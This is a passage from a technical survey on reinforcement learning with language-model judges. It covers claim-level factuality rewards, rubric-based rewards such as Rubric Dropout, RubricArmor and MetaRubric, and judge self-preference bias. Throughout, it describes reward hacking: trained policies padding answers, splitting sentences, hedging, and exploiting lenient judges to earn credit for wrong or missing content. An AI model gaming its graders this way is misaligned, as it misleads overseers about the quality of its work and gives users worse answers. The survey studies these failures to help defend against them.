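| RLFH, Qwen2.5-7B, precision | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| RLFH, Llama-3.1-8B, precision | 0.639 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.686 |
| CorVer, Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy (%) | 30.3 | 35.5 | 37.7 | – |
| FARCA, Qwen2.5-3B, average of four tests (%) | 17.9 | – | 24.4 | 25.4 |

The finer reward scored higher in every comparison. CorVer gives the clearest breakdown. Rewarding only the final answer and format brought accuracy to 32.6%. Including the corpus counts in the reward as a single averaged score added 2.9 points, and attaching them to their own sentences instead added another 2.2. Fan and colleagues trained each version only once, and nearly half of the 2.2-point gain comes from TruthfulQA, the smallest of the five test sets.

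The RLFH results are harder to interpret because precision can rise when a model says less. On biographies, Qwen answered 65% of the prompts after training with the whole-answer reward and 59% with the claim reward, and its correct facts per answer fell from 20.2 to 17.5. The claim reward may simply have made Qwen more cautious. Llama's results on HotpotQA are better evidence for the claim reward. Llama answered every question, and it gave 6.2 correct facts per answer with the claim reward, compared with 3.6 with the whole-answer reward.

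### What a wrong verdict does

When a judge's errors are random, rewarding each claim separately makes the effect of correcting one claim easier to detect, even though a single verdict is noisier than an average over many. Suppose an answer has 40 claims and the judge gets each one wrong 15% of the time, independently. Correcting one false claim raises the expected precision score by 0.018, but the judge's errors alone give that score a standard deviation of about 0.056. If the claim has its own reward of 0 or 1, correcting it raises the expected reward by 0.7, and the standard deviation from the judge's errors is only 0.36.

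But if a judge errs systematically, for example by always accepting vague statements, both kinds of reward teach the policy to write such statements, and a reward on the statement itself should teach it faster. Finer credit would then speed up reward hacking along with useful learning. This argument rests on how the update works. The comparisons in the table measure quality at the end of training, so they don't show whether over-optimisation starts sooner.

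FARCA tries to discount unreliable verdicts. It breaks the policy's reasoning into claims and checks them against the Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. A small verifier model returns a support score *h* between 0 and 1, which FARCA rescales to *r* = 2*h* − 1. It then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the check again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict evidently depended on that evidence, so its weight *w* (between 0 and 1) is high. The advantage for the claim's tokens is

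*A*′ = (1 − *w*)*A* + *w* *r* |*A*|,

where *A* is the advantage of the whole answer.

For example, "1901" might appear in an answer with an advantage of +1.41, and the verifier might return *r* = −0.8. If removing the key sentence changes *r* to 0, *w* is 0.96 and the advantage becomes −1.03. If removing it changes *r* by only 0.05, *w* is 0.37 and the advantage stays positive, at +0.48.

In a pilot study with human labels, three verifiers were all more accurate on claims whose scores depended more on the evidence. However, if the policy invents a teaching post that no passage mentions, removing a sentence of evidence barely changes the score, so the rule gives the verdict a low weight. Even if the verifier firmly rejects the claim, the invention keeps about a third of a good answer's positive advantage, and training still makes it more likely. The paper's results don't separate invented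 claims from claims that the evidence contradicts.

Treating every verdict as fully reliable lowered FARCA's average on the four factuality tests from 25.4% to 24.4%, and so did spreading credit over whole sentences. Plain GRPO on the same questions scored 23.2%, and the strongest competing method scored 23.6%. FARCA also scored 63% on MATH-500, a maths benchmark, while GRPO trained only on the maths problems scored 55%. Checking facts in Wikipedia questions probably didn't cause that gain, so the training runs may have differed in other ways too, and the comparisons between methods deserve some caution.

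Finer supervision does not always improve results, either. FSPO averaged 20.0% in the same experiments, below plain GRPO, although it improved all four models in the CorVer experiments.

### Splitting, merging and hedging

Once rewards attach to sentences, the policy can change its reward by changing where sentences end. RLFH's reward for informativeness is

1.2 × log(1 + *G*),

where *G* is the total importance value of the sentence's claims, with a lower limit of −0.9. For Qwen, a relevant fact is worth 0.75. Assuming natural logarithms, two such facts earn 1.10 in one sentence and 1.34 in two, with no change in what the answer tells the reader. FactAlign's rule creates a similar incentive. If each claim passes 90% of the time independently, a sentence with three claims is accepted 73% of the time, whereas three sentences with one claim each are accepted 90% of the time.

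Under CorVer, merging claims into one sentence can instead benefit a model, because CorVer checks only the first valid pair in each sentence. One trained model wrote that the Philadelphia Flyers had beaten the Buffalo Sabres in game 5 on May 19, 1975. The deciding game was game 6, on May 27. The sentence still earned the top reward, because the first pair concerned only the team and its opponent. The same answer stated the Flyers' 1975 win twice in slightly different words, and both versions earned the top reward.

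When Fan and colleagues checked every pair and used the lowest count, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 66.2% to 61.3%. They suggest that true but minor details often have low counts, so the stricter check penalises too many of them.

In RLFH's table of values for Qwen, a hedged claim earns 0.35 if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong, compared with 0.45 and −1.7 for a plain one. Hedging therefore gives a higher expected reward when the claim has less than a two-thirds chance of being correct, which seems reasonable. But the published prompt for checking claims offers only the labels "correct", "vague" and "wrong", and its worked example marks a claim containing "likely" as correct. With that prompt, a policy could add "likely" to a true claim without lowering its reward.

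These incentives follow from the formulas, and the CorVer example shows that such sentences can earn full reward, but not that training made them more common. Showing that would require counting claims per sentence, repeated statements and hedges before and after training. Wen and colleagues counted claims and refusals, which revealed the drop in Qwen's answers. They describe the trained model as more cautious but give no figure for hedging.

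A model's writing style may change when a language model scores its reasoning directly. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-8B, one rewarded by GPT-4o-mini for the quality of its reasoning and one by fixed programmatic checks. GPT-4o rated the first model's reasoning 2.2 on average and the second's 3.4. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores often produced informal, self-questioning text, possibly because the judge mistook that style for careful reasoning. This is an impression from reading the outputs, and the paper doesn't count how often it happened.

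## Grading against rules and rubrics

Unlike rewards for single sentences, a rubric can penalise omissions, because it lists what a good answer should contain, such as the likely cause of a symptom or advice to see a doctor. It can also cover tone, format and anything else a person can describe.

The criteria may be the same for every prompt, like the principles in *Constitutional AI*, or specific to one prompt. A general criterion such as "the answer is well organised" needs writing only once, but it doesn't distinguish a right diagnosis from a wrong one. Prompt-specific criteria can, but someone has to write them for thousands of prompts. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. For training, developers often have language models write the rubrics, as in RubricHub, a large collection that three of the studies below use.

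### From verdicts to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct form of the method. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the weight available. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form that also covers undesirable behaviour:

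reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

HealthBench instead subtracts points for undesirable behaviour and divides by the weight of the desirable criteria alone. If the desirable criteria are worth 20 points and the undesirable ones 10, an empty answer scores 10/30, or 0.33, with the formula above and 0 with HealthBench's. For any given prompt, the two scores differ only by a constant and a scaling factor, so the choice makes no difference to GRPO unless the developer sets negative scores to zero.

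Grading against a rubric takes far less computing power than checking every claim, because one call to the judge usually covers the whole rubric. Many criteria have several parts, and Mahmoud and colleagues instruct the judge to accept such a criterion only if every part is met. If the criterion introduces its examples with "such as", one example is enough.

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and compare it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and returns a single score. Explicit aggregation lets a developer see which criterion lowered an answer's score. Under implicit aggregation, the judge can treat one omission as fatal and another as trivial, but the developer can't see how it weighed them.

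### How well graders agree with experts

HealthBench includes 60,896 physician labels for comparing graders with physicians. The labels cover 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, using 34 criteria that physicians wrote for use across many conversations. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's grader, reached a macro F1 of 0.71 against these labels, while the average physician reached 0.65 against the other physicians. If met and unmet criteria were equally common and the errors balanced, 0.71 would mean that 71% of verdicts were correct. The grader is therefore about as reliable as one physician, but physicians often disagree about these criteria.

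*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 0.62. The grader matched the physicians on criteria about emergency referrals (0.65 for both) and did worst on those about complex responses (0.45, compared with 0.57 for the physicians).

Mahmoud and colleagues tested graders on prompt-specific criteria, using about 3,200 expert labels for medicine and about 3,200 for science. The graded answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

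| Judge | Macro F1, medicine | Macro F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

These scores are higher than on HealthBench, probably because it is easier to check whether an answer mentions a particular fact than whether it is clear or suits the user. The judges' scores are also close together. Although GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper and trails the others by only about four to seven points, it was far worse than gpt-oss-120b as a judge in training.

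### Winning back the points for a missed decision

A weighted sum can favour the worse answer even when every verdict is right. Suppose a man writes that he has had chest pain for an hour and that it spreads down his left arm. Answer A tells him to call an ambulance. Answer B tells him to have a friend drive him to his doctor later in the week, and adds a good deal of accurate background. (The rubric is invented.)

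| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | Met | Missed |
| Tells him not to drive himself | 4 | Met | Met |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | 4 | Met | Met |
| Lists three other possible causes | 4 | Missed | Met |
| Describes the tests a hospital would run | 4 | Missed | Met |
| Explains the long-term risk factors | 4 | Missed | Met |
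| Total | 30 | 18 | 20 |

Answer B earns 0.67 and answer A 0.60, so training makes answers like B more likely. The minor points are also easier to learn, because a model can add risk factors to any answer about the heart but must work out from the details of this man's case that he needs an ambulance.

One remedy is to group the criteria and award a group's weight only if all its criteria are met. If the first three criteria form one group and the last three another, A scores 18/30 (0.60) and B scores 12/30 (0.40). But the result depends on the grouping. If the criteria are instead paired in table order, B wins again, 0.53 to 0.47, because the score still adds points across groups.

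*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested both kinds of reward on medical questions. The team trained Qwen3-4B for 300 GRPO steps on RubricHub prompts, with a small model from ByteDance's Doubao family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policy on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own rubric, which is the kind papers on rubric training usually report. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' shared criteria, which training never used. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

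| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

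With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28.1, to less than half the original model's level. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of those points, about a third, and also raised coverage. All figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

ProRubric rewrites each group of criteria as a short description of what a good answer achieves, and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group's credit. On the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the policy trained with ProRubric replied with 5,277 characters and met both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be too wordy. The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both.

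The team also edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. With the weighted sum, naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping removed the reward for naming an item (−0.3), but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8. Grouping therefore seems to have helped mainly by no longer rewarding padding. It did little to enforce the decisive criterion, although it does so in the chest pain example.

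Length may explain more of the damage than the paper suggests. The paper rules out length as the cause because appropriateness barely recovered when the answers became 42% shorter, but those answers still averaged 6,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model. A strong KL penalty kept answers to 4,100 characters and appropriateness at 49.3, although coverage rose by less than two points. Because that penalty limits every kind of change, this result doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

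The effect also varies by domain. On four general criteria for appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised them by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered only about 3 points in science, where the rubrics require derivations and a model can't meet the criteria by mentioning a term.

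All these scores come from a judge that agrees with physicians only moderately, and the same model wrote ProRubric's groups. When GPT-5.6-luna graded the medical answers, the original model scored 33.7, the weighted sum 14.4, verbatim grouping 22.4 and ProRubric 20.3. The collapse and partial recovery also appear with this second judge, but ProRubric's small advantage over verbatim grouping does not.

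### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had reported a similar reversal in May 2026. They distinguish two causes. In verifier failure, the training judge gives credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. In rubric failure, the verdicts are right but the rubric leaves out something that matters.

One study measured verifier failure by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, with otherwise identical settings. A panel of three outside judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as rewards. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from their verdicts, not from the criteria or their weights.

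Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated the share of their weight that all three outside judges rejected. They call this the exploitation rate. It is a conservative estimate because all three judges must reject a criterion for it to count.

| | Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | Science, GPT-4o-mini | Science, gpt-oss-120b |
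|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrong acceptances, as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. By the end of the medical run, the panel rejected about two thirds of the newly credited weight. The rejection rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

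Some of that rise may not be exploitation. Once a policy stops improving, a noisy judge accepts many of the newly credited criteria at one checkpoint and rejects them at the next, so the share of wrong credit can grow even if the policy hasn't found a new way to exploit the judge. But performance on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, also declined. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

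The wrong credits fall into three kinds of similar size, according to a classification by GPT-5.4 and a smaller model:

- partial satisfaction (36%), where a criterion requires several things and the judge accepts some of them
- inferred content (35%), where the judge credits something the answer only implies, or accepts a claim without the required explanation
- loose matching (29%), where the answer covers a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific point

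GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions hardly changed during training. Splitting criteria that have several parts would be a natural way to reduce the largest group of errors, although it would also create more small criteria for a weighted sum to reward.

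Measuring rubric failure requires a comparison without the rubric. The team took the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric in view, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
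|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This result is unsurprising because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only about 9% rewards the absence of errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should include, but they can't list every way it might mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims.

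The comparison without a rubric puts long answers at a disadvantage, because its prompt includes instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate padding down. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because a longer answer with more false medical claims is worse for almost any reader.

A better training judge also reduced this damage. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. Even in science with gpt-oss-120b, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric. Each configuration had a single training run, so small differences between runs mean little.

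Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of it to the weighted sum. An extra experiment in the clinical study supports both explanations. Adding one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping achieved. Combining the new criterion with ProRubric raised it to 43.1, still 11 points below the original model. Part of the gain comes from training towards the test, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

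In both studies, researchers had to infer a judge's errors by comparing it with other judges, which may share some of them. CHERRL, from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by planting known biases in the judge. The researchers can then check whether a method detects that the policy has begun to exploit those biases, and how soon. However, planted biases may be simpler and more consistent than the errors judges make on their own, so a method that works in CHERRL may not detect those errors.

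### Hiding criteria at random

If a criterion appears in every rubric, a policy can learn one trick that satisfies it and use that trick on every prompt. For example, an answer that opens with a bulleted summary will usually pass "well organised". Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make such tricks less reliable by leaving a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. They grade all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric so that GRPO can compare them fairly.

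They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models on questions from other sources. The medical questions came from the hard part of HealthBench, and the science questions came from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. The table shows the average score the stronger judge gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

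| Policy and domain | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Without dropout, the 8B science policy peaked at 67.5 and lost 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria hidden, it peaked at 69.8 and lost 16.4 points by the same step. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a far better model than training with dropout to step 600, but a developer needs a stronger judge to recognise the peak. Hiding 60% of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than hiding none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

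The mathematics also suggests that dropout delays the learning of tricks but does not prevent it. Averaged over many random selections, dropout multiplies every answer's advantage, before scaling, by the same factor, so a trick that is rewarded under the full rubric is still rewarded on average. Dropout also adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion, which may slow the learning of narrow tricks more than broad improvement. The paper offers this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

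Rubrics often state one requirement twice in different words. If two such criteria are each hidden independently half the time, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout hides criteria with similar wording together, which raises that figure to 50%. It improved the late scores further in both domains and at all three model sizes. A method that gave more weight to criteria on which the answers differed did worse than no intervention, scoring 27.0 on the medical test.

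The stronger judge in these experiments still graded against rubrics, so the results are evidence about verifier failure but don't show whether readers without a rubric would prefer the answers.

### Repairing rubrics before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose RubricArmor, a method that looks for gaps in a rubric before training begins. A language model acting as an attacker writes an answer meant to earn full marks despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate model confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted change.

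For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would then earn full marks, so the fix is to add a check for that kind of error.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question ranked the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The best competing method reached 74.0% and RubricArmor 77.1%. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, averaging 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one benchmark. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

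The team then trained three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 everyday requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubrics. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 15.6 to 24.3, compared with 22.8 for the best competing rubrics. Qwen3-4B rose only from 40.0 to 42.4, compared with 42.2 for the next best. These benchmarks compare whole answers, so they can reflect qualities that the training rubric omits, which Rubric Dropout's tests mostly could not. But the main experiments don't track wrong credit during training, so the good results after correcting for length and style are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

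A policy that generates answers over many training steps may find, by chance, rubric defects that an attacker did not test for, which is the argument for revising rubrics during training.

### Revising rubrics during training

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) starts from a verifier failure in which the judge credits content that isn't in the answer. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

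To see how often this happens, they took 1,000 training answers judged correct and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a chosen criterion. As a control, they deleted only general statements that the criterion didn't require.

| Judge | Still credited after deleting the required content | Still credited after deleting general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

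Removing the content a criterion required made little more difference to GPT-4o-mini's verdicts than removing filler. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would inflate the figures in the first column. Even so, those figures are far above the 10% to 20% of verdicts that were wrong acceptances when Mahmoud and colleagues tested the same judge on ordinary answers. An answer that keeps the surrounding text but omits the required content is much harder for a judge to reject, and training can make such answers common.

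MetaRubric addresses this by having the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the credit for that criterion. If the judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for content, the answer gets at most 0.1. Because the same judge gives all three scores, the method adds a separate check in which a small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the relevant facts using only the policy's answer. The reward increases when the small model answers correctly.

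Each prompt also has a second version in which one important fact is different, such as the patient's age, and the rubric is changed to match. A stock answer that ignores this fact will fail some criteria on at least one of the two versions.

At the end of each training stage, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It keeps their order of importance, so an optional point can't outweigh an essential one. It also rewrites vague criteria based on the policy's latest answers, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Each rewrite has to keep the original meaning and improve agreement with reference verdicts on cases held out for this purpose. Without these conditions, the rubric could drift towards whatever the policy already does.

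Fan and Yoon tested the method on medical questions with several language models, including some that also take images. Compared with GRPO using a fixed judge, it raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points. The gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points on the hard part of HealthBench and 1.3 to 3.8 on two benchmarks with images. PubMedQA has known answers, so measuring that gain doesn't rely on another judge. However, the two setups differ in scoring, prompts, weights and wording, so the comparison doesn't show how much revising the rubric contributes.

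### Choosing what to check

*RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, 2025) replaces the complete checklist with a critic, a second model that reads the policy's answer and names the defect it rates as most likely, such as a false claim or an input on which a program would fail. An external validator then checks only that point. Training rewards the critic for finding real defects and the policy for answers in which the critic can't find one.

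This saves most of the checking, and minor points can't compensate for a serious defect if the critic finds it. Because the critic keeps learning, it can also adapt to new kinds of error in the policy's output, which a fixed rubric cannot do even after it has been repaired. The paper tests the method on factual writing and on code, and reports better results than checking everything or using a reward model. In both tasks the validator has firm evidence to check against, either a source or a running program. The medical criteria on which physicians themselves disagree would be a much harder test, since the critic could be rewarded for objections that the validator wrongly accepts.

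## Self-preference and length bias

The graders in the rubric experiments gave credit for content that an answer lacked. A judge's score can also depend on who wrote the answer and how long it is. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers, or those of its model family, higher than their quality warrants. Length bias is a judge's tendency to let an answer's length affect its score, independent of its content. Both biases distort comparisons between finished models. In GRPO training, the damage depends on whether the bias differs between answers to the same prompt.

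### Separating self-preference from quality

How often a judge picks its own answers over another model's is not enough to show self-preference, because a judge that writes better answers should pick them more often. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. A panel of three outside models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had underrated its own answers even though it chose them more often than Llama did.

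Chen and colleagues therefore measure self-preference with what they call the DBG score:

DBG = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the outside panel gives the same answers

The panel is an imperfect standard. On 100 pairs that people also judged, it chose the same winner as they did 74% of the time, although the stronger model's overall win rate was similar according to the panel (66%) and to people (63%).

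Small judges have far higher DBG scores than large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version 2.1. The small model's score may have little to do with self-preference, because random guessing could also produce a high score. Its answers were compared with those of a 70-billion-parameter model and presumably lost nearly every time. If the panel prefers the small model's answers in 5% of cases and the judge guesses at random, it picks its own answers 50% of the time and its DBG score is 45 points. Errors can also cancel out, so a judge that overrates its worse answers and underrates its better ones can score near zero.

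Tasks with checkable answers don't need a panel. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned the instructions in IFEval (such as "no commas") and the hidden tests in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, into yes-or-no criteria that a program can check. Twelve models then judged one another's outputs. The paper measures each judge's self-preference by dividing its false-positive rate on criteria that its own outputs failed by the same rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

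On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On LiveCodeBench, most judges showed a clear self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 20, even though it was the most accurate judge and gave the right verdict on 97% of the criteria. That ratio may partly reflect test difficulty, because GPT-5 probably fails mainly the hard tests, where a mistake is difficult to see in anyone's code, while weaker models also fail easy ones. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 is not adjusted for it.

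On HealthBench, where no program can check whether an answer meets the criteria, the majority verdict of five judges served as the standard. Self-preference shifted a model's score by up to 10 points. It was stronger for criteria on communication and emergency referrals than for those on accuracy, and stronger for undesirable behaviours than for desirable ones. On IFEval, self-preference was considerably stronger when a judge compared two answers than when it checked an answer against criteria.

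Another approach is to compare only answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the answers of 20 other models, and paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer from these pairs, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs without its own answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. The two scorers differed by 0.54 points on average, so many "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. However, on cases chosen to be difficult, people who grouped the answers by quality agreed with about 80% of the classifications.

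### Preference for the same model family

A training judge is often a larger model from the policy's own family, so it may favour the policy even when it judges none of its own text. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge saw its own answers.

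A judge's support for a family is the share of comparisons that the family's answers win, with ties counting half. The naive measure of self-preference is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other families. The corrected measure compares the support a family's answers get from their own family's judge with the support they get from the other three judges.

| Family | Support from own family's judge | Support from other judges | Corrected measure | Naive measure |
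|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

The naive measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, although both judges favour their own family by the same amount. Their scores on this measure differ because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families and Yi's were the worst. Across the four families, the naive measure correlated with answer quality at 0.95.

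The corrected family preference averages 6.7 points. It did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for answer length or for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons. It may be an underestimate, because 55% of the comparisons changed winner when the answers were swapped. The study counted these comparisons as ties, which removes any family preference in them along with the effect of order.

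### Uncertainty, familiarity and recognition

A judge may prefer its own wrong answer only because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. If it couldn't solve the problem, it may also be unable to grade anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by rerunning four earlier studies with a control. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. Only the amount by which the first probability exceeds the second counts as self-preference.

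Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The 89.6% is an average over judges that differ greatly, and it appears to include reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge votes for its own worse answers less often than for other models' worse answers. GPT-4, for example, was 18 percentage points less likely to vote for its own worse news summaries than for other models'. The Qwen2.5 judges were more likely to vote for their own worse answers than for other models'. The table gives the probability that they voted for their own worse answer, in percent, and how far it exceeded the probability for other models' worse answers, in percentage points. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

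| Qwen2.5 judge | AlpacaEval, own worse answer | Excess | MMLU, own wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 | – | – |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 | 53.9 | +2.8 |
| 7B | 37.6 | +4.9 | 52.8 | +10.3 |
| 14B | 24.9 | +9.2 | 60.0 | +12.9 |
| 32B | 22.3 | +11.9 | 67.6 | +17.1 |
| 72B | – | – | 62.0 | +19.3 |

The smallest judge chose its own worse answer half the time and another model's worse answer just as often, so its huge DBG score is explained by guessing. Among larger judges, the excess of the first rate over the second grows with model size on both benchmarks. The larger models are better judges on AlpacaEval, but a larger share of their remaining errors comes from self-preference. The MMLU figures for the largest judges are based on only 50 to 70 wrong answers each.

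This control separates a judge's self-preference from its general weakness at grading. A policy graded by a copy of itself earns reward from both. On MMLU, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one more than half the time, and most of those errors would remain without self-preference.

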